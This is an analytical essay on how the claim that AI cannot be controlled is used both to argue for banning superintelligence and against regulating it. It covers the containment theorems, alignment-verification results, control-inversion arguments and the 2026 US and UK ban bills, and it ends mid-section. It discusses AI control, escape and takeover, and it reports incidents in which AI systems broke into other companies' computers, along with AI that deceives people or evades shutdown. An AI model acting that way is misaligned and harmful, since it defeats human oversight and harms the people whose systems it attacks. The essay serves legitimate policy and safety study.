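# How the claim that AI cannot be controlled is used both for a ban and against regulation

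## What it means to say that AI cannot be controlled or detected

Two opposed camps claim that nobody can control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One concludes that governments must ban its development, while the other concludes that regulating developers is a waste of effort because no law will control the technology.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, which holds that "the only reasonable response" to the risk of extinction is to stop AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act as people intend. By contrast, a commentator quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) says that humans "no longer have the capability of regulating a world of machines".

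### Control of the system and control of development

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers do not agree that any such system exists yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only have roughly the breadth of human ability. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations (FLOP) or numbers of chips. A pause halts the building of more capable systems until a stated condition is met. A ban legally prohibits building a class of systems, either indefinitely or until there is proof of safety.

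"Control" can refer to control of an AI system or control of its development. Control of the system means that people can direct, correct or stop it once it is running. Control of development means that governments can decide whether anyone may build such systems, and if so who and where. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A state can close down a reactor programme even if no engineer could run the reactors safely. Encryption software does what its user tells it, but anyone can copy it across a border.

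| | Governments can control development | Governments cannot control development |
|---|---|---|
| **People can control the system** | Regulate: allow building, on conditions that keep people in control | Spread good safety methods as widely as possible, since rules will miss some builders |
| **People cannot control the system** | Ban, or pause until someone finds a way to control it | Regulation looks futile, and so does a ban; prepare for the consequences |

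A ban makes sense in only one of the four cells, where people cannot control the system but governments can control the industry. Somebody who says only that "AI cannot be controlled" has not said whether governments can control the industry. The futility argument, which rejects a rule because the rule cannot achieve its aim, depends on governments being unable to do so (the right-hand column) and does not require any view about whether people can control the system. The table is crude because both kinds of control come in degrees. A government that can stop nine projects out of ten falls somewhere between the columns.

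Yampolskiy's survey shows how easily the two get mixed. He lists, under one heading, statements about machines that outwit their makers and about governments that cannot keep up. One statement, that extreme intelligences would be hard to control "either by the groups creating them, or by some international regulatory regime", covers both. The list also includes a short "theorem", by another writer, that the *global* control problem has no solution. The argument starts with someone building an advanced AI program and proving it safe. Somebody else then copies the program, removes the safety features and distributes the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it. In a variant, somebody else invents an equally capable program with no safety features and distributes that.

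This argument is about people who copy, alter and publish software, while the original safe program works as designed throughout. It depends on the assumption that authorities cannot stop these people from distributing the altered program beyond recall. That assumption, which no proof will settle, may well be true of a small file that runs on a laptop, but it is much less obvious for a program that needs a warehouse of chips.

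### The halting problem and the harm checker

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), makes the best-known mathematical argument that an AI system cannot be controlled. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is known as the halting problem. No such procedure can exist because a programmer could always write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

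Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also be a perfect halting checker. The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that someone has written a procedure Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and answers correctly whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run T on I, and then run HarmHumans, a routine that certainly harms people and takes a finite time. T runs in isolation from the world, so it does no harm by itself.
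3. HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T finishes. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE if and only if T halts on I.
5. T and I could have been anything, so the checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do this, and so the checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound and follows fairly directly from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no procedure can tell correctly in every case whether a program has it. Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, because displaying superintelligence is itself a property of this kind.

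To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, meaning that it can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then require checking every program it might run. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Under this assumption, no single algorithm solves the containment problem for every case.

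The last three words of that definition matter because a strategy that blocks everything would contain any machine. The paper mentions the extreme option of sealing the system in a Faraday cage and forgoing its benefits. So the theorem rules out a controller that stops every harmful action and never stops a harmless one, but controllers that err on the side of refusal remain possible.

The theorem is also about arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that engineers study particular programs instead. No procedure can predict all programs, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics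 with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), an earlier application of the halting problem to machine morals, also notes that undecidability does not rule out an algorithm that answers correctly for some inputs.

Alfonseca and colleagues grant that formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that a restricted machine would be useless for the problems people want AI to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, because those require Turing-complete programming languages, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input. CSER answers that developers could design an AI, even a superhuman one, not to run arbitrary subroutines, because those problems are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper can in principle execute any program, but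 nobody infers from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

CSER has the stronger logical argument here. A Turing-complete language is no obstacle in itself, since the harmless printing program uses one too. The remaining dispute is an engineering forecast about how much generality a useful superintelligence needs, and neither side has a theorem that settles it. CSER does not claim that prediction will be easy in practice. Complex programs can have consequences that nobody intended, which CSER calls a great potential source of risk.

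In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can check every possible AI, and propose building systems from parts with proven properties, with a guarantee that the whole system always stops. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), works through the simplest case, an ordinary neural network that performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L of them, but for L = 300 that is already about 10^90 inputs. A design that needs less computation runs a judge alongside the network and substitutes a harmless default whenever the judge rejects an output. If the network runs in a loop, as it does when developers turn a language model into an agent, the system is no longer guaranteed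 to stop unless something like a step counter forces the loop to end.

The weak point in Melo and colleagues' argument is the assumption that somebody has already written a computable function that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. They acknowledge that defining this function is the main practical difficulty. They have therefore shown that undecidability is avoidable, but not how to make a superintelligence safe.

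Finally, the theorem concerns a procedure that is never wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues write that approximate methods leave, in the best case, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Computability theory therefore sets no minimum error rate above zero, though it does not guarantee that anyone will reduce the error. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), lacks the sentence about approximate methods and goes straight from the impossibility result to other undecidable problems. Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee that a phone application will not start a war. They write that it is "not obvious" whether that sort of practical safety would carry over to a superintelligence, and computability theory cannot answer the question.

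The publicity left out most of this. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* makes the strong claim in its title, though its text gives the correct one, that no single algorithm can decide whether an AI would do harm. IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* stated that the team had shown control to be impossible.

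### From no guarantee to no control

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who opposes building superintelligence, acknowledges that the halting argument holds only for arbitrary programs, but his own case is broader. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and he concentrates on what he regards as the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

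He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has judged that exercise would do them good. He argues that explicit control is unsafe because people give bad orders, and that delegated control gives people no control. Implicit and aligned control trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither.

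He also offers a short proof against explicit control, in which a person gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so either way it has failed to follow an order.

The paradox does prove that no agent, human or machine, can carry out every order that can be put into words. But it does not rule out control in the sense of being able to direct, correct or stop the system. A machine that replied that the order made no sense and waited for the next one would be as controllable as before.

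The argument depends mainly on a premise about standards. Yampolskiy concludes from his survey that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe. Many engineers would accept that about any machine. He then adds that "with respect to potential existential impacts, there is no such thing as partial safety", which means that AI without a guarantee of safety is not safe at all. This shift is clearest in the version he wrote for general readers, published in Daily Philosophy. *The Uncontrollability of AI* opens with the view that AI "could never be fully controlled", and some paragraphs later says that "no version of human control over AI is achievable".

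The premise has some merit, because extinction allows no second attempt and a small risk repeated every year adds up. If the chance of an irreversible failure is p per year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. With p at 0.01%, it is about 99%, so partial safety has to count for something. Neither level of risk amounts to a guarantee, but it would be strange to call the two systems equally uncontrolled. Yampolskiy seems to accept partial safety at one point, where he describes an equilibrium in which developers give up some capability for some control, and says that such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

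He accepts that designers could in theory avoid Rice's theorem by building a checkable system, but says that in practice the first AGI will probably come from people who did not try to build one. He estimates the odds from attendance at a leading machine-learning conference, which draws more than 10,000 people, while its safety workshop draws perhaps 100. He takes this to mean that about 1% of researchers care about safety. If they are ten times as productive as the rest, he calculates, there is at most a 9% chance that the first AGI has safety built in from the ground up, and a 91% chance of "an arbitrary AI".

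The numbers are very rough, as he would probably concede. Conference attendance in 2020 is a poor guide to who will build the first AGI. The argument also misreads "arbitrary" in Rice's theorem, where it means that the checker must handle every possible program. A system that careless people build is still one particular program, possibly a very opaque one, and the theorem does not rule out verifying things about it. The estimate does reflect a worry about how incentives in the AI industry affect developers' conduct, which is what regulation tries to change.

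Much of the rest of Yampolskiy's evidence consists of impossibility results from other fields, on the principle that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem. The principle is valid, but it applies only if the sub-problem must be solved perfectly, and often it need not be. For instance, he quotes the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who showed that a regulator that responds to error can never be 100 percent efficient, because a perfect one would remove the error signal it relies on. A household thermostat is such a regulator, and people find it satisfactory even though it never holds a room at exactly the set temperature. Ashby compared his limit to the conservation of energy, a law that looked merely negative at first but proved very useful to engineers.

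The short proof of unpredictability has a similar structure. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions an intelligent system will take", even when its final goals are known. If a person could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all of its decisions.

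If the argument works, it rules out predicting every decision, but safety seldom requires that. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves but can confidently predict that it will make only legal moves and win. To be safe, people need to know that a system's action will be one they can tolerate, which can be much easier than knowing which action it will be. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an old proposal of Yampolskiy's own, to restrict a confined AI to answering yes or no. Anyone can predict that such a machine will give one of those two answers, however clever it is. Whether its answers could still do harm by misleading the person who acts on them is a separate and serious question. Yampolskiy himself notes that unpredictability in his sense does not exclude better-than-random statistical prediction.

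His most intuitive point is that there is no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. Babies get more intelligent adults to look after them, but they don't control those adults. This is a reasonable ground for alarm, but the argument rests on a lack of examples and leaves open how long control might last and how much of it people would need.

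### What the results of 2025 and 2026 assume

Newer papers have moved from harm in general to the narrower question of whether anyone can verify alignment. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, lists five barriers to finding an aligned system, checking it, learning it, storing it, and keeping it aligned through further training. According to Großmann's summary of the result on checking, verifying that a sufficiently expressive system meets a stringent safety requirement is coNP-complete in certain settings. One bad input is enough to refute a claim of safety, but confirming the claim means ruling out all bad inputs, and no known method does this quickly in every case. The result depends on the system being expressive enough and the requirement being strict enough.

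Großmann reports two further results from 2026. Agarwal shows that deciding whether a system has a given alignment property over its full range of inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. He also shows that no finite number of observations can in general certify such a property when the range of inputs is unbounded. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results, and they do not imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to check.

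Großmann's own conclusion fits neither camp. He thinks that alignment is ill-defined, unsolvable in general and insufficient even when solved. He infers that AI safety is a permanent task of risk control in which technical work should complement political and institutional measures.

The most sweeping claim comes from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint. He argues that no verifier of a highly expressive AGI can certify every safe system, and no unsafe one, in a reasonable time. He also argues that if a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can tell from its current safety whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Having a second AGI supervise the first does not help, because someone would then have to verify the supervisor.

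Gumbau Mezquita is partly answering Melo and colleagues. He accepts that a checker can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he objects that a self-modifying system will later become a different finite system, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover all such systems. He argues that no procedure can do this in general, because of a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

How much the argument shows depends on how AGI is defined. Gumbau Mezquita defines it as Turing-complete and capable of open-ended self-modification, and calls a system "narrow" if its behaviour has stopped evolving. By that standard, even an extremely capable model would be narrow once its developer had frozen it. The argument therefore warns against letting powerful systems rewrite themselves without limit. It is a weaker argument against building powerful systems at all, unless one also believes that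 competition will force developers to allow such rewriting. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues similarly. It uses Gödel's and Turing's results to derive undecidable behaviour for any sufficiently expressive AI system, and assumes that AGI would have to be such a system.

A regulator could also accept part of the trilemma and give up completeness by licensing only systems it can verify. This would keep some safe systems off the market, which is a drawback, perhaps a large one, but hardly a loss of control.

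### Two meanings of "undetectable"

The claim that AI dangers are undetectable is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that inspection can miss a harmful property inside a model. Researchers have published formal and experimental results showing this, and Großmann surveys several of them. Or it may mean that a secret project to build a dangerous system can go unnoticed.

No theorem supports the claim that secret AI projects cannot be detected, since Turing's and Rice's results are about programs, not data centres. Training a very large model takes large numbers of specialised chips, a site to house them, electricity, cooling, and staff who know what they are working on. Whether a foreign intelligence service or an inspector would notice all this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a site with a hundred thousand chips and one with a few hundred. It may also change over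 time, since better chips and training methods let a developer do the same work in a smaller space.

Confusing the detection of dangerous properties in a model with the detection of the chips and data centres used to train it leads to bad inferences in both directions. The difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a model does not show that a ban would be unenforceable, and satellite pictures of data centres do not show that governments could tell safe models from dangerous ones. The difference also affects how a legislature might write a rule. A law that permits only models without dangerous properties needs a reliable test for those properties, whereas a law that forbids training above a certain amount of compute depends on finding and counting chips, which an inspector can do without understanding the model.

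## The argument from uncontrollable AI to a ban

Advocates of a ban usually reason in four steps.

1. Nobody could control a superintelligence, including the company or government that built it.
2. Losing control of one would be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Governments can still prevent anyone from building one.
4. Governments must therefore prohibit it.

The argument assumes that engineers cannot control superintelligence but that governments can control its development. These claims are consistent because controlling a system is different from controlling whether it is built. The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that people can do without superintelligence or can get most of its benefits from AI they can control. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted this, arguing that a restricted machine would be useless against epidemics and climate change.

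### Why nobody could keep control

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for the first step in his paper *Control Inversion*. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This standard is fairer to engineers than Yampolskiy's demand for a guarantee, because a system could meet it without being perfectly safe. Aguirre thinks that a superintelligence would still fail it.

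One reason given for thinking AI cannot be controlled is that control sets people against the machine, which would be faster and a better strategist. Another is the difference in speed, which matters even if the system wants what people want. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company, so that fifty days pass there while she takes a day to think about a decision. She still has the title and the right to give orders, but in practice other people run the company.

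The analogy of the slow executive shows why an off switch might be of little use, since somebody has to know when to press it. It is less convincing as a proof, because an executive who cannot follow events can still forbid some actions in advance, such as selling the head office. The analogy alone does not show that such limits would fail. Aguirre also needs his claim that a cleverer opponent would find a way round them.

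He also argues that competition between developers, economic pressure to delegate work to machines, and the ability of AI systems to spread on their own would weaken whatever controls engineers devised. Much of this argument concerns how companies behave, and strict regulation might relieve the pressure on them as effectively as a ban would. Aguirre concedes that a route to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist" if developers formally verified their systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually, but they would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities to follow it. His claim is therefore mainly about superintelligence built the way companies are now trying to build it. He declines to advocate any policy in the paper, but in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he urges governments to keep AGI and superintelligence from being built and recommends AI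 tools that people direct.

Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that control is impossible in principle, but he recently defended it on practical grounds. In The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast's episode *Roman Yampolskiy*, the cosmologist Brian Keating raised an argument, which he attributed to the physicist David Deutsch, that humans can explain anything explainable and so could understand an AI well enough to control it. Yampolskiy agreed that an average person with a pencil, paper and infinite time could probably work everything out, but he objected that nobody has infinite time and no human could check a proof a billion pages long. He added that a system just like a human but a billion times faster would leave people no time to react.

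This is a sensible answer to Deutsch and to CSER's point that a person with pencil and paper can execute any program. However, it depends on how large the gap in speed and memory turns out to be, and on whether people would have other machines to help them check. Keating introduced the claim to his listeners as "Provably impossible", but this argument does not prove impossibility.

### From lost control to catastrophe

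An AI that nobody controls might do nothing terrible, so advocates of a ban need a separate reason to expect disaster. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, gives one in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British radio station LBC. The article describes swarms of autonomous systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity and overpower governments and their security services.

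Some of the dangers that advocates cite do not involve loss of control. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour warn that powerful AI might seize power from the American government or might enable the companies that build it to do so. In the second case, the company would still control its AI. That danger is a good reason to restrict such companies, but it is in tension with the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence.

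Much of the remaining evidence is testimony. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

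These people know the technology well and have little to gain by alarming the public about their employers' products. Still, their figures are personal estimates that nobody can check, and Hubinger's is consistent with humanity most likely being fine. The case for a ban still holds, because a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for most people to stop. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported a bill to ban superintelligence because the technology could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The second step is easier to defend as a claim about a serious risk of something irreversible than as a prediction.

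### From a pause to a permanent ban

Earlier appeals asked for much less than a permanent ban. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies in 2023 to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the link to impossibility explicit in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion essay written before GPT-5 came out. He takes from Yampolskiy's work that people cannot understand or predict advanced AI, and infers that any safety measure will be probabilistic. He expects AI that reaches human level to improve itself into a superintelligence almost overnight, and then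 to exploit even the smallest hole in its restraints. He therefore thinks executive orders and industry standards do harm, because they encourage developers to carry on, believing that somebody will find a solution in time. He concludes that the world should pause the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, while it debates safety.

Hunt's conclusion is milder than the reasoning supports. If nobody can ever find a solution, a debate won't produce one, so the reasoning leads to a permanent ban.

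Hunt reports that Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, replied to him that nothing in the real world is perfect, only good enough or not good enough, and that what counts as good enough depends on how the technology develops. Yampolskiy himself replied that partial solutions might be better than nothing, and that research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt suggested that a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

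It is a joke, but it shows where the two men differ. They agree that only probabilistic solutions exist, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten billion. Neither number comes from an impossibility theorem. Safety research would be worthless at Hunt's odds, while at Yampolskiy's it would have some value, though hardly enough to persuade anyone to go ahead.

Yampolskiy's own proposal makes the length of the halt depend on research. He told Keating that he wants a pause in frontier development until somebody solves control, and added, "If I'm right and control is unsolvable, that moratorium becomes a permanent ban." If he is wrong, he expects to enjoy the benefits in about ten years. People who are unsure whether control is impossible can support the pause without settling that question, but they still have to say what would count as a solution. If the test is a proof that no superintelligence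 will ever escape control, Yampolskiy's arguments imply that nobody will pass it, and the pause is a permanent ban from the start. A test like Aguirre's five requirements would give researchers a target.

The open letter of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, also makes its ban conditional. The ban on developing superintelligence would last until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Miotti notes that the letter's signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. People with such different politics could sign partly because the letter gives very little detail about how the ban would work.

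### How much other AI to restrict

Miotti writes that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" to reduce the threat of extinction. He argues that governments should instead prohibit superintelligence worldwide and let other AI development continue, because defence, science and the economy need it. If control is impossible in principle, he is right that extra time achieves little. But if the difficulty is practical, as most of Aguirre's paper suggests, a slower pace would give researchers time to work on it, and his claim is too strong.

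ControlAI also wants international agreements to regulate and monitor the "precursors" of superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour define these as the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building it, including compute and the AI systems already in use. They want every country to ban superintelligence, alone if necessary. But precursors have military, scientific and commercial uses, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. The provisions of these agreements would take effect only once enough countries had joined.

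This is why ControlAI opposes the ban on new data centres in the United States that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would respond by moving abroad or by improving their algorithms on the data centres they already have. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent now costs about $73, more than 500 times less.

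The figure is also a problem for their own proposal, because if the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling like that, any government that wants to prevent superintelligence will have more and smaller projects to watch each year. Leahy and Alfour also complain that American companies publish key techniques, lose staff to foreign competitors and guard their models badly. They present all this as a case against deregulation, but it is equally evidence that the knowledge needed to build advanced AI has already spread, which makes prevention harder.

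### The bills in Washington and London

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders argued that AI companies' leaders admit that they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control, so it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. The announcement cites as evidence recent incidents in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' computers.

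These incidents support the first step without relying on Turing. They show that developers have lost control of systems well short of superintelligence, but it is less clear whether they show that control is impossible. In Anthropic's case, the models seem to have reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* An ordinary safety rule might have prevented that.

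The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The pause covers "advanced" systems, which the House version generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that companies would afterwards have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment.

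The definition seems to have changed before the bill reached Congress. The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Under that wording, the permanent ban would cover AGI. If the law's definition instead requires a system to surpass humans in most fields, a system that only equals them could be legal once the pause ended, provided it had none of the other prohibited abilities.

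The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which may matter more in practice. Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The bill uses "precursor" to mean a dangerous trait, while ControlAI uses it for chips and current models.

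Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The sponsors' announcement supports this, since the incidents it describes are unauthorised cyberattacks. The sponsors could reply that their summary has the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to repair a model instead of abandoning it. That helps only if the company can remove the trait and the department can tell that it is gone.

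The American pause is a unilateral restriction on precursors by Leahy and Alfour's logic, because it would stop work on advanced models in one country before others had agreed to anything. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill directs the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary".

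Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both went to committee in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the 3 November elections, and Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill would still need President Trump's signature, and his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

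The British bill, which ControlAI drafted and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, defines superintelligence differently. Mondaq reports that it defines the term as AI that can seriously damage national security because of its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition depends on loss of control and makes no comparison with human intelligence. It could therefore cover a narrow system that is very good at disabling government networks but has no scientific ability, and it would exclude any system that could not undermine the authorities, however intelligent.

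ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban superintelligence and let ministers monitor and restrict its precursors. It would also commit Britain to seeking an international prohibition. Sobel argues that delaying international talks increases the danger that people will be unable to control AI, and wants the subject on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 next year.

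More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November 2026. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support, and Mondaq thought this one was unlikely to get much further.

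### A ban as the simpler rule

A less familiar argument for a ban starts from the weakness of governments and does not require a theory of superintelligence. To license AI models, a government has to decide which ones are safe. Its officials must understand the models, keep up with new ones and recognise when a company's safety tests are inadequate. Most governments have few people who can do this, and AI companies can pay those people more. If Sanders is right that the companies do not fully understand their own systems, officials reading the companies' reports are even less likely to understand those systems.

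A ban takes less expertise to administer than detailed regulation. A town council can forbid building on a flood plain without employing anyone who can calculate whether a particular house would withstand a flood. Similarly, inspectors can enforce a limit on compute without predicting how a particular AI system would behave. On this view, a government's incompetence at regulation is a reason to choose a cruder rule, whereas a sceptic would see it as a reason to have no rule.

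The American pause follows this reasoning fairly closely. It is based on a count of operations and lasts until the new department has the staff and rules for a more refined approach.

The permanent ban lacks this advantage. To apply it, somebody must decide whether a system surpasses humans in most fields, or could disempower humanity. As TechRadar notes, regulators would have to determine when improvements across a broad range of abilities become unacceptable. The British definition also requires a forecast of what a system could do to the authorities if it tried. An official who looks for a tendency to deceive may miss one, because inspection can fail to reveal harmful properties inside a model. These judgements are at least as hard as those a licensing agency makes, and a mistake could send someone to prison.

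The argument from simplicity supports a limit on something officials can measure, such as compute, much better than it supports a ban on superintelligence by name. Such a limit will also restrict some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. People who distrust official judgement may accept those errors, but they should not call the American or British bill a simple rule.

### The power a ban requires

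Critics can object that any ban strict enough to work would give the state more power than ordinary regulation does. Both bills provide for close monitoring. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the American department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them. It also reports that the government could seize intellectual property and assets connected to violations, and that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. HK01 reports that the ban also covers owning or funding a prohibited system, that employees who make no decisions could be barred from the industry for ten years, and that the government could dissolve an offending company.

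ControlAI's proposals for dealing with other countries go further. Leahy and Alfour suggest sanctions, tariffs or embargoes against countries that automate too much of their economy. They also say that countries have a legitimate right to self-defence against any country that pursues superintelligence, which, taken seriously, implies a willingness to use force.

Advocates answer that these powers are normal for such a dangerous technology. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and Casar says that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Advocates also argue that the state would lose far more power to a superintelligence than citizens would lose to the state. Leahy and Alfour describe uncontrollable AI as something that could stage a coup, and a government overthrown that way could not protect anyone's liberty.

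The second answer works only for someone who already accepts the first two steps of the argument. The first answer depends on how many people the law would affect. As long as only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, inspectors can concentrate on a few very large sites and leave everyone else alone, which is less intrusive than much ordinary business regulation. As training gets cheaper, inspectors enforcing the same ban would have to watch many more people, each with much less equipment. The objection may therefore be weak now but strong in ten years, and an advocate of a permanent ban has to answer it for both periods.

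### Which steps the impossibility claim supports

The impossibility claim supports only the first of the four steps, that nobody could control a superintelligence. The theorems rule out only a perfect controller of arbitrary programs, so advocates rely on speed, competition and recent incidents to argue that people would lose control in practice. They also need evidence about what such a system would do to show that the loss would be catastrophic, and evidence about chips, money, inspectors and foreign states to show that governments can prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

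Advocates can weaken the case for prevention by relying too heavily on the claim that control is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. If so, no inspector can reliably tell whether someone has broken a law that bans superintelligence and defines it by its abilities. Anyone who believes this and still wants a ban has to draw the legal line lower, at a quantity that inspectors can measure before the system exists.

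## The argument that regulating AI development is futile

Opponents of restriction usually dispute the third step in the case for a ban, the claim that governments can still prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

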